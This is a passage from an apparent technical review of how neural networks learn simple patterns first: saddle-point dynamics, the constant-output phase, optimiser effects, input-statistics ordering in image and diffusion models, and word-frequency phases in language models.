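The new unit can also be a copy of an existing one, if the two split the original outgoing weight. In ReLU networks, the copy's incoming weights can have a different size, as long as they point in the same direction. In linear networks, the new unit can be any combination of the existing ones. Repeating this step puts the solutions of networks with one, two, three and more units inside a single wide network.

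The paths between these saddle points follow what the paper calls invariant manifolds, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on them. For example, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A network with 1,000 hidden units can therefore behave like a network with one for a long time. In each stage, the weights move away from a saddle point, staying near a manifold with one more effective unit. The loss drops quickly, then training slows again near the best solution for that number of units.

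### Why one unit grows before the others

Random weights never lie exactly on such a manifold, but Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms that bring them close to it, one based on the data and one on the initial weights.

Theorem 4 covers two-layer networks in which each unit's activation is linear in its weights. While all weights are small, the errors are nearly equal to the labels, and unit i follows

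dvᵢ/dt = Σʸˣuᵢ and duᵢ/dt = (Σʸˣ)ᵀvᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are its incoming and outgoing weights. Along a mode of strength sₖ, the weights grow as εe^(sₖt) from a starting size ε. The strongest mode reaches size 1 at t = ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then, the weights along mode k have a size of about

ε^(1 − sₖ/s₁).

In the eight-input task with an input bias term, the constant mode has strength 0.99 and the next mode has strength 0.33. If ε is 0.001, the weights along the next mode are about 0.01 when those along the constant mode reach 1. The output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, so the next mode contributes about 0.0001 to it. By then, all hidden units have aligned with the constant mode and act as a single unit.

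The theorem also allows ties, such as the one between the constant mode and the top split when there is no bias term. In that case, the network goes straight from zero to two effective units.

The initial weights matter more when a unit's activation is quadratic in its incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax function. Proposition 5 shows that the unit with the largest start then outgrows the others. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with the solution

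v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.009. At t = 99, the first reaches 1 while the second is still at 0.08. Under linear growth, dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1. A 10% difference between random starting values is therefore enough to make the network learn with one unit at a time.

The two mechanisms give different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations. Making the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in linear attention. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more heads. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect.

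### Where a constant output fits

In a network without an output bias term, the sequence starts at a saddle point where all weights are zero. There the network outputs 0 for every input, which is the OCS under squared error only if the mean label is 0. The next saddle point may be the OCS, depending on the data and the bias terms. Zhang and colleagues note that in two-layer linear networks with an input bias term, this saddle point can be the OCS under the conditions that Rubruck and colleagues found.

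With an output bias term, the OCS comes one step earlier. A network with no hidden units and a trainable output bias can output any constant, and its best solution is the OCS. Adding hidden units with zero weights makes this solution a fixed point of the full network's training. By the paper's measure, the OCS then has zero effective units and comes before every solution that uses the input.

Sigmoid units give a similar result without any bias terms. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the weights are small, the simplest non-zero term of the activation function dominates early learning. For a sigmoid, this term is the constant ½, its value at zero. If H hidden units have tiny incoming weights, the output is about ½Σvᵢ for every input, and gradient flow gives

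df/dt = (H/4)(ȳ − f).

With 50 hidden units, the output covers 95% of the distance to the mean label by t = 0.24. It moves to the OCS immediately, without first staying at zero.

Learning the average output may also explain the first stage of training in the paper's experiments on real images. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to tell two MNIST digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. Each network had two outputs, with labels (1, 0) for one digit and (0, 1) for the other. The loss fell in two steps, and the plateau between them was longer for pairs of digits that are harder to distinguish, such as 3 and 5.

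Suppose the two digits are equally common and their mean images have the same norm. Each mode of Σʸˣ then moves the two outputs either together or in opposite directions, and the mode that moves them together is stronger whenever the mean images overlap. Because the two labels sum to 1, this mode fits best when both outputs are 0.5 for every image, which is the OCS. For 3 and 5, the singular values that govern the two steps are 4.62 and 1.38, which under these assumptions correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.84 between the mean images. The paper doesn't measure the distance to the OCS, so the link to the OCS is an inference from the data.

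### When learning has no stages

Learning in stages requires initial weights close to a manifold on which the network has too few effective units to fit the data. Large random weights don't meet this condition, so the loss falls smoothly. Large weights can meet it if they are low-rank, meaning they have few independent patterns. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell immediately and then reached its first plateau.

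Learning also has no later stages if one hidden neuron is enough. A linear network with a single output needs only one, so its only saddle point is at zero. This agrees with the earlier two-example calculation, in which a two-layer network with one output and an input bias term learned the mean and the slope together.

Two-layer tanh networks meet only some of the requirements. With small weights they behave almost like linear networks, so their hidden units all turn toward the same direction. But tanh units with the same direction and different sizes don't add up to a single tanh unit, so the network has no manifold to follow and probably doesn't learn in stages in general.

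None of these cases rules out an early OCS phase. With a fixed neural tangent kernel, a network never visits a saddle point, but it can still learn the constant mode long before the others. A network can also learn in clear stages without ever giving every input the same non-zero output.

The theory covers a range of architectures but is incomplete. It identifies resting points and manifolds in networks of any depth, but analyses weight growth only in two-layer networks. According to the paper, researchers have proved the full sequence of stages only for diagonal linear networks, in which each weight acts on a single feature.

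### Leaving the first saddle point in deep networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how deep ReLU networks without bias terms leave the saddle point at zero. When the weights are very small, gradient flow first changes the direction of the weight vector and hardly increases its length. Once the vector reaches an escape direction, which gradient flow no longer changes, its length grows rapidly. The escape direction with the fastest growth is called the optimal escape direction.

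The paper's main theorem states that the weight matrices in deeper layers are nearly rank one in this direction. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that doesn't belong to the largest one is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c),

where c depends on the data and the escape speed. This is a weak bound. With c = 1, it falls below 10% only after about 6,600 layers, and for a network with six layers it exceeds 1 and gives no information. The experiment is more convincing. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second one appeared later in training.

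With a rank-one output layer, the output is a fixed pattern multiplied by a number h(x), so every image gets scores in the same proportions, but their size can still vary between images. Under squared error, the escape speed for a given h is proportional to the length of the vector Σh(xᵢ)yᵢ. For N images in K equally common classes, this length is h₀N/√K if h responds to every image with size h₀, and h₁N/K if it responds to only one class, with size h₁. With ten classes, the equal response is therefore faster if it is more than 1/√10, or about 32%, as strong as the response to one class.

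This is another possible reason why Rubruck and colleagues saw no early OCS phase on separated digits. If each class has one image and these images do not overlap, a hidden unit with weights of fixed length can respond equally to all K classes with exactly 1/√K of the strength it could have for one. Neither direction then has an advantage, whereas overlap between images would favour the equal response.

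With cross-entropy, the initial errors are the labels minus 1/K. If the classes are balanced, these errors sum to zero over the images for each class, so the network is already at the OCS and an equal response to all images has an escape speed of zero. The network's first escape must therefore make its outputs depend on the input.

Escape from the first saddle point can be more complex than in a linear network. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points with alternating labels on a circle. For a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank-one matrices had a speed of 0.41, but a direction with a rank-two first layer had a speed of 0.5, and wider networks escaped along the rank-two direction more often. They only conjecture what happens at later saddle points.

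Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work out how long the first escape takes for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They assume one output, inputs with zero mean, and small initial weights of scale ε in the first r layers only. Up to a constant factor, the escape time is

- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^(−(r − 2))/Γ if r is 3 or more,

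where Γ is the length of the average of yx over the data. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. With ε = 0.01 and Γ = 1, the formulas give 4.6 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four.

Because the inputs have zero mean, adding the same constant to every label doesn't change Γ, so the average label doesn't help the network escape. The paper's networks have no output bias term. With one, a network with several small layers would still learn the average label quickly, then stay near the OCS for a long time before using its input.

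Rawal and DeWeese also find that a network needn't learn several features of the target in separate stages. When a network with one output leaves the first saddle point, it simultaneously learns all the features that correlate with the input, in proportions that the data fix in advance.

### How the optimiser changes the order

In these theories, gradient descent learns strong modes first because they produce larger gradients. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, removes this difference in size. It combines the gradient of a weight matrix with momentum from earlier steps and splits the result into singular vectors and singular values. It then sets all non-zero singular values to approximately 1 and uses the resulting matrix as the update.

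In a two-layer linear network with equalised singular values, a mode's weight in each layer grows at rate 1 until the mode reaches its target. The mode's size is the product of the two weights, so if they start near zero, it is about t² at time t until then, regardless of the mode's strength.

In the eight-input task, we can treat the input bias term as part of the first weight matrix and apply the equalised update to it. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned when it has learned 95% of the constant mode:

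| Mode | Gradient flow | Equalised singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 95% |
| Top split | 1% | 32% |
| Middle splits | 0.5% | 48% |
| Bottom splits | 0.3% | 84% |

With equalised updates, the output for a top-level label is already 0.63 for inputs that have the label and 0.32 for the others, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 under gradient flow. The early OCS phase nearly disappears, although the architecture, data and initial weights are the same. An output bias term might restore it, depending on how the term is trained, because Muon's rule applies only to matrices.

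Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found the same loss of ordering in a theoretical analysis of linear networks and linear attention. With a simplified version of Muon, modes grow at the same rate and attention heads develop together, while gradient flow learns them one by one.

In one experiment, they added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit, so a convolutional network could use either the handwriting or the pixel. With SGD, the network relied mainly on the handwriting for much of training. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier, and at the end of training it followed the pixel more often when the two disagreed. Making the pixel brighter reversed this difference between the optimizers, because the pixel then became the stronger feature, which SGD learned first.

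In another experiment, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, but it did this poorly when trained with Muon. The researchers attribute the difference to SGD's gradual learning, which favours solutions that several tasks can share.

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam also weakens simplicity bias. When two-layer ReLU networks were trained to classify points from several Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible boundary. Adam also did better on datasets with misleading features. However, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could beat both Adam and Muon when the misleading pixel was faint, so the better optimiser depends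 on which feature is stronger.

Neither paper measured the distance to the OCS, and the comparison of Adam with gradient descent concerns the final boundary rather than the order of learning. A small calculation suggests how Adam could affect the average. In its first steps, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the earlier single-layer model with a bias term and inputs of 10 and −10, gradient flow at first changes the slope part of the output 100 times as fast as the mean, but equal parameter steps change it only 10 times as fast. With inputs of 0.1 and −0.1, the mean at first changes 100 times as fast as the slope part under gradient flow, but only 10 times as fast with equal parameter steps.

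### Simplicity and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple functions without an order in time. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a model p and N examples, the expected length of this description, apart from a part that is the same for all models, is

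L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. A complex model with a smaller D beats a simple one once

N > (L_complex − L_simple)/(D_simple − D_complex).

This formula also applies to the constant prediction. Suppose 80% of the labels are 1 and the input determines every label. The label frequency takes only a few bits to describe, but encoding the labels with it takes 0.72 bits per label. If a perfect model takes 1,000 bits to describe, the constant gives the shorter total description for datasets of up to about 1,400 examples. For a dataset that small, the constant is the best final solution, which is different from an early phase that a network later leaves.

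The researchers tested the formula on coloured MNIST digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, shape was reliable, and a pattern of pixels at the edge was very accurate but required memorising many patterns. They trained new networks on datasets of different sizes. With larger datasets, the networks relied on shape instead of colour in one set of experiments, and on the edge pattern instead of shape in another. The dataset sizes at which these switches happened correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976, although the switches were more gradual than predicted.

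Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by adding up the extra loss a network had on new examples before it had seen enough data to learn the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network can learn from few examples. Their experiments varied the number of examples, not the number of training steps, so they don't show which feature a network learns first during a single run. The number of examples and the number of steps rise together only when a network sees each example once, as language models often do.

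## Averages of inputs and averages of outputs

Simplicity bias can also concern the statistics of the inputs. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed a "distributional simplicity bias", in which a classifier first tells inputs apart by simple statistics, such as the average image of each class, and only later uses more complicated ones. This differs from learning the average output, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve averages and occur early in training. A network that uses class averages already gives different outputs for different inputs, while a network at the OCS gives the same output for every input.

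### Means, covariances and higher moments

The first moment of a set of inputs is the mean of each feature. Second moments are averages of products of two features, which become covariances once the means are subtracted. Higher moments are averages of products of three or more features.

Two classes can differ at any of these levels. Suppose each input has six pixels, and the three groups of pixels below vary independently of one another within each class:

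| Pixels | Class A | Class B | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average 0.5 | Average −0.5 | Mean |
| 2 and 3, each +1 or −1 | Always equal | Always opposite | Covariance |
| 4, 5 and 6, each +1 or −1 | Product always +1 | Product always −1 | Third moment |

In both classes, pixels 4, 5 and 6 each average zero and no two of them are correlated, so these pixels separate the classes only through the product of all three. If 80% of the inputs belong to class A, the OCS gives class A a probability of 0.8 whatever the values of the six pixels. According to distributional simplicity bias, a network uses pixel 1 first, then pixels 2 and 3, then pixels 4 to 6.

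The linear theory connects the two kinds of average. In a two-layer linear network with an output bias term and small initial weights, only the covariance between labels and inputs drives the weights once the bias term has reached the mean label. With labels of 1 for class A and 0 for class B, this covariance is

q(1 − q)(m_A − m_B),

where q is the share of class A and m_A and m_B are the mean inputs of the two classes. The network therefore learns the average label first and the difference between the class means second. In the six-pixel example it stops there, because pixels 2 to 6 are uncorrelated with the label.

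### A ladder of synthetic copies

Refinetti and colleagues first analysed a perceptron, a single unit with a sigmoidal activation function, on two equally common classes. Its weights turn first towards m, the difference between the class means, and then towards S⁻¹m, where S is the covariance within the classes. If m = (1, 1) and the two features are uncorrelated within the classes, with variances 4 and 1, the direction changes from (1, 1) to (0.25, 1), so the perceptron gives less weight to the noisier feature. Fourth-order statistics later turn the weights further towards the best boundary. The boundary remains a straight line, so the perceptron uses more of the data's statistics without computing a more complex kind of function.

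This model leaves out the average output because its labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, its inputs have zero mean, and it has no bias term.

For real images, the researchers built a ladder of increasingly accurate copies of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 on the original and on each copy, from the same initial weights, and always tested it on real CIFAR-10 images:

| Training set | What it reproduces | Steps with the same test accuracy as real data | Passes through the data |
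|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 | 0.13 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 | 2.6 |
| cifar5m, images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 | 5.1 |

The Gaussian copy contains only class means and covariances, so these are enough to reach the accuracy of the first 50 steps. The higher-order approximations are less exact, because no distribution matches the first three or four orders and has nothing above them. The two more realistic copies probably differ in their third- and fourth-order statistics, yet their accuracy curves stayed together long after both had diverged from the Gaussian curve. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order information matters at that stage.

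The same order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks (LeNet and DenseNet121) and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. That network's initial weights were large and strongly correlated, so the order does not depend on starting from independent random weights.

These curves can't show whether an OCS phase came first. All the training sets have ten equally common classes and therefore the same OCS. A network with constant outputs would score 10% on the test images whichever set it was learning from, so the curves would also coincide during such a phase. The paper reports only test loss and accuracy, and with balanced classes the loss usually has no initial drop that would reveal the phase.

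### Edited and erased statistics

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones throughout training. They used ConvNeXt V2 (a convolutional network) and Swin Transformer V2, each in several sizes, and RegNet-Y. The five datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs in ten classes.

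In one test, the researchers edited the images of one class, such as aeroplanes, to have the mean and covariance of another, such as birds, while changing the pixels as little as possible. A network that relies on these statistics should classify the edited aeroplanes as birds. Random guessing would do so 10% of the time, and a fully trained network should do so less often because it still recognises the aeroplane. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt classified the edited images as the new class more than 40% of the time after 1,024 training steps. When the researchers changed only the distribution of each pixel separately, the effect lasted from about step 16 to step 4,096 and peaked at step 512.

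The other test used maximum-entropy images, which match chosen statistics of a class and are otherwise as random as possible. The researchers drew each pixel independently to keep only first-order information. Early in training, some networks classified these speckled images more accurately than real ones. Accuracy on first-order images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also had the right covariance. It then declined, often to below 10%, so the loss on first-order images fell and then rose. This decline was small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, probably because random images with the right means and covariances look much like real digits and clothes. Network size made very little difference to these results.

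The later rise in loss is stronger evidence than matching accuracy curves because it shows that the networks stopped relying on statistics they had used before. However, it doesn't rule out an early OCS phase, because a network's predictions can follow the class means while all its probabilities are within 0.001 of 0.1. This may well have happened at step 16, when the learning rate for ConvNeXt and Swin was still below 1% of its maximum. SVHN would allow a clearer test because the digit 1 is much more common there than the digit 9, but the test would require measuring each output's distance from the OCS.

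Belrose and colleagues motivate the order with a Taylor series of the loss around the mean input μ. For a single feature, it is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L′(μ)E[x − μ] + ½L″(μ)E[(x − μ)²] + …

If inputs lie between 0 and 1, higher moments tend to be smaller, and the nth term also contains the factor 1/n!. Low-order terms should therefore dominate at first, and training should be able to reduce the loss most through them. The argument is heuristic and assumes a smooth loss, but a ReLU network's loss is only approximately smooth.

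The first term of the series, L(μ), is the loss the network would have if every input were the mean image. Averaged over the labels, this term is smallest when the network outputs the OCS for the mean image. The average output therefore belongs to the zeroth-order term, and the class means belong to the first-order term.

### Amplitudes before phases

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates simple from complex statistics in another way. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). If an image's statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine all correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. The distinction between amplitude and phase applies at every frequency, so it differs from spectral bias.

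They trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden units and bias terms in both layers to tell pictures of cotton (label 1) from pictures of lace (label −1). They then tested it on pictures whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the network did equally well on normal and swapped pictures, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped ones, because it had begun to use phases.

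A "search phase" preceded both stages, and the paper plots the average output for each class over time. Of the studies of input statistics, this one comes closest to measuring an input-independent stage, because the two class averages must be equal while the network gives the same output for every input. But the averages can also be equal when individual outputs differ. And if both classes are equally common, the OCS is 0, so a network with small weights starts near it.

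Phases are hard to learn on their own. Ricci and colleagues prove that if all waves have equal average strength, a single unit needs on the order of N³ examples to find a signal in the phases, where N is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 picture, N³ is about 17 million. In natural images, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. When the researchers gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, so that only phases distinguished them, networks learned much faster than when all amplitudes were equal. ResNet-18 showed the same effect on CIFAR-100 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes. The shape of the data's spectrum therefore affects how soon a network uses higher-order statistics, even when the spectrum carries no information about the labels.

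In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers also set the mean image of every class to zero. This removed both the class means as a clue and the shared mean image that helps networks learn the average output. Any early OCS phase in that experiment would have to come from the network itself, but the researchers did not look for one.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It is trained to predict the noise added to real images. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in such models, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on real images and on two Gaussian datasets, one matching only the mean of the real images and the other matching both their mean and covariance.

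All three losses were equal at first. The loss on the copy with only the right mean then became higher than the other two, while the losses on real images and the second copy stayed equal for about 1,000 steps. After that, the network did better on real images than on either copy. The researchers saw the same sequence on CelebA.

Constant outputs would also make the three losses equal at the start. The noise has a mean of zero, so the OCS is zero at every pixel, and a network that always predicts zero has the same loss on any set of images. The paper does not measure how much the outputs varied between inputs.

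Some diffusion models predict the clean image instead of the noise. Their average output is the average input, because the OCS is the mean training image. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved the training of a linear model of this kind, Wx + b, where x is the noisy image. Away from the direction of the mean image, the weights learn a direction with variance λ at a speed proportional to σ² + λ, where σ² is the noise variance.

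Suppose the mean image has a squared length of 100, the images have variance 10 in every direction, and W and b start at zero. At σ = 1, their equations imply that the average output learns about ten times as fast as the other directions, so the model at first returns something close to the mean image for every input. At σ = 20, the average output quickly gets about 22% of the way to its target, then slows to about 1/500 of the speed of the other directions. The model then comes close to the OCS at the end of training rather than early on. Such a noisy picture carries little information about the clean one, so the trained model returns the mean image plus only 2.4% of the input's deviation from it. Practical systems rescale their inputs, which changes these speeds.

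### Low-order patterns or frequent ones

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats distributional simplicity bias as an established finding. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the findings but question what they mean. They suggest, without testing it, that networks may simply be biased toward frequent patterns, and that low-order patterns are frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. In a photograph, for instance, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness almost everywhere, while any particular arrangement of edges is rare.

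Part of the objection is well supported. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that networks learn images successfully because brightness changes slowly within objects and abruptly at their edges, and because these statistics look the same at different scales. Without such structure, they argue, the same architectures may fail to learn.

However, frequency alone can't explain the theoretical results. Bardone and colleagues analysed a model in which every example contains two patterns, so both are equally frequent. The first is a direction along which the inputs have extra variance. The second is a direction along which the variance is ordinary, but the distribution is unusual in a way that only higher-order statistics reveal. In d dimensions, a single-unit denoiser needs roughly d examples to learn the first pattern, up to logarithmic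 factors, and at least about d³ to learn the second. With d = 100, that is roughly a hundred examples for the first and at least about a million for the second.

The gap isn't fixed, however, because the denoiser can find both patterns with roughly d examples if their strengths are correlated across examples. A defender of the objection could also count extra variance as a kind of frequency, but the claim would then be close to the familiar rule that networks first learn the directions in which the data vary most.

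The six-pixel example suggests a direct test of whether networks learn low-order patterns or frequent patterns first. Pixel 1 would indicate the class in 10% of the training examples and be random in the rest, while the product of pixels 4, 5 and 6 would indicate it in the other 90%. The network should use pixel 1 first if low order matters more, and the product first if frequency does. Varying the percentages would show how much more frequent a higher-order pattern must be to be learned first. Marty and colleagues came close to this design with coloured digits, where the simple clue was the less reliable one, but they compared datasets of different sizes instead of stages of one training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers rarely manipulate training data in this way at realistic scales because of the cost.

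The same experiment could test for a constant phase if one class made up 80% of the examples. Rubruck and colleagues place the OCS before the stages that Refinetti and Belrose describe, but they did not test their networks on inputs with altered statistics. The studies of input statistics did not measure the distance to the OCS.

### How far the order extends across architectures

Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers all used simple input statistics first, whether trained with SGD or variants of Adam, so the order doesn't depend on one type of layer. The datasets are less varied. Most contain small images in ten or fewer classes, although Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in text. Refinetti and colleagues did not test the full ImageNet dataset because they would have needed a separate generative model for each of its 1,000 classes.

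Architecture does affect the order in which networks learn second-order statistics. In Wang and Pehlevan's linear theory, a direction with a tenth of another's variance takes about ten times as long to learn, and diffusion models built from fully connected layers behaved similarly. Convolutional U-Nets learned many directions almost at once. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to small local filters, because in their theory sharing weights across positions speeds up learning without removing this order. The result is compatible with Bardone and colleagues' finding that their U-Nets learned covariances before higher-order statistics, since that finding does not depend on the order among the covariances.

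Biderman and colleagues describe a case that none of these theories clearly covers. OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, appears to learn the spatial dimensions one at a time. Its early predictions resemble the final shapes flattened into fewer dimensions. As with the OCS, the pattern is in the outputs, but the flattened shapes already differ from protein to protein. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether existing theory could have predicted this pattern.

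## Language models: word frequencies before context

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training it is therefore a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes, some much more frequent than others. Under cross-entropy, the OCS gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. These probabilities form the unigram distribution. A language model at the OCS would give "the" the same probability after "on" as after another "the".

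### A four-token language

Suppose a text alternates between "the" and an animal. The animal is "cat" half of the time, "dog" a quarter of the time and "fox" a quarter of the time. A bigram predictor, which looks only at the current token, then does much better than the OCS:

| Predictor | Probabilities for the next token | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | ¼ for each token | 2.00 |
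| Unigram distribution (OCS) | the ½, cat ¼, dog ⅛, fox ⅛ | 1.75 |
| Bigram predictor | After "the": cat ½, dog ¼, fox ¼. After an animal: the 1 | 0.75 |

The losses are in bits (logarithms to base 2), and one bit is 0.693 nats. Moving from the uniform guess to the OCS lowers the average loss by 0.25 bits but raises the loss on "dog" and "fox" from 2 to 3 bits. During an early OCS phase, a language model should therefore get worse at predicting rare tokens, much as a classifier gets worse on a rare class.

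Researchers measure how far a model is from the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the tokens follow another. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, the unigram distribution has an average divergence of 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit from the bigram distributions.

### First measurements

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four language models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and keep a running memory, and two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. One model of each type predicted the next token from the text before it, and the other filled in a missing token from the text on both sides.

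All four moved towards the unigram distribution early in training and later moved away from it. The effect was strongest in the LSTMs. The measurements are good evidence of an early OCS phase because the researchers computed the divergence for each prediction before averaging. The later move away is also evidence, because if the models had come closer to the unigram distribution only because it resembles the correct answers, they should have stayed close as they improved.

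The loss on individual words changed as the four-token example predicts. An untrained model's loss was about 14.9 bits for every word, the loss of a uniform guess over about 30,000 tokens. The loss on "lollipop" first rose above this level, towards the value given by the word's low frequency, and fell only later.

The models approached the bigram distributions next. Their divergence from the bigram distributions had already fallen during the unigram phase, but Chang and Bergen attribute most of that fall to learning the token frequencies. After the models began moving away from the unigram distribution, they kept approaching the bigram distributions for a while, then moved away from those too.

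In the same study, word frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when a model learned a word, but only about 1% in children. Part of this difference may come from how the study defined learning. It counted a word as learned once the model's loss on it was halfway between that of a uniform guess and the model's best value. In an LSTM, the halfway point for the word "for" was 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. The word is more common than that in English, so a model at the OCS would count as having learned it without using any context.

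Meister and colleagues found that their translation models matched the unigram distribution early in training, again across all contexts. The models took hundreds or even thousands of training steps to reach it.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, looked for the phase in a less direct way. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence got the higher probability. A model at the OCS would always prefer the sentence with the more common words, whatever their order. This rule alone solves seven of the 67 types of grammar problem perfectly and gets eight completely wrong. The scores of a small GPT-2 correlated strongly with those of a unigram model at first, but this correlation soon dropped, and a bigram model then became the best match among the n-gram models. (An n-gram model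 predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it.)

The small GPT-2 did not move neatly from word frequencies to bigrams. Early in training, it resembled n-gram models, but it more closely resembled a model that averages all the preceding words and ignores their order. It may therefore have learned to use the identity of the preceding words, such as words on the same topic, before it learned to use their order.

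### A comparison of three architectures

The broadest evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from five families:

| Family | Architecture | Parameters | Training text | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
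| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | The Pile | 10 up to 410 million, then 1 |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | OpenWebText | 4 |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | OpenWebText | 6 |
| Parc-Mamba | State-space model | 130 million | OpenWebText | 6 |
| Parc-RWKV | Recurrent network | 169 million | OpenWebText | 6 |

Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer compares every token with all earlier ones. The researchers trained the last three families themselves for 4,000 steps. They trained models with the same random seed on the same text in the same order, so differences in the data could not hide differences between architectures or be mistaken for them.

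They then tested the models on words in web sentences absent from both training corpora. For each word, they compared the logarithm of the model's probability with the logarithms of the word's 1-gram to 5-gram probabilities in the training text. If a five-word sequence never occurred in that text, they used a shorter one and multiplied its probability by 0.4.

In every family, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first. The peaks for bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams followed in that order. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models.

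Longer n-grams partly reflect word frequency as well, so Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression with three predictors: unigram probability, 5-gram probability and how similar a word's meaning was to the preceding words. It showed three phases:

1. The weight of unigram probability rose steeply from about zero, while the weight of 5-gram probability did not rise.
2. The unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose.
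3. The changes slowed and the weights began to settle.

When the unigram weight peaked, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. After the first 32 steps (64 or 128 in the two smallest models), they always explained at least half.

The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models usually entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger Open-GPT2 model entered them later than the smaller one. The OpenWebText models generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though they processed about half a million tokens per step and Pythia about two million, so the number of tokens seen did not determine the timing.

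The three architectures trained on identical text made very similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, whether or not they shared an architecture.

### How constant the outputs were

These correlations show the order of the phases, but they can't show by themselves that any model reached the OCS, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Suppose a model of the four-token language gives each token a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 0.1. Its log-probabilities correlate perfectly with the log-frequencies, but the probabilities are 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, which is almost a uniform guess, and the loss has fallen only from 2.00 to 1.95 bits.

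KL divergence doesn't have this problem. Belrose and colleagues used it on Pythia models and found a similar order, with the models approaching the unigram distribution first and then the bigram distribution. Together with the measurements on GPT-2, BERT and the LSTMs, this result makes an early OCS phase likely in transformers and LSTMs. For Mamba and RWKV, the evidence is the correlation with word frequency.

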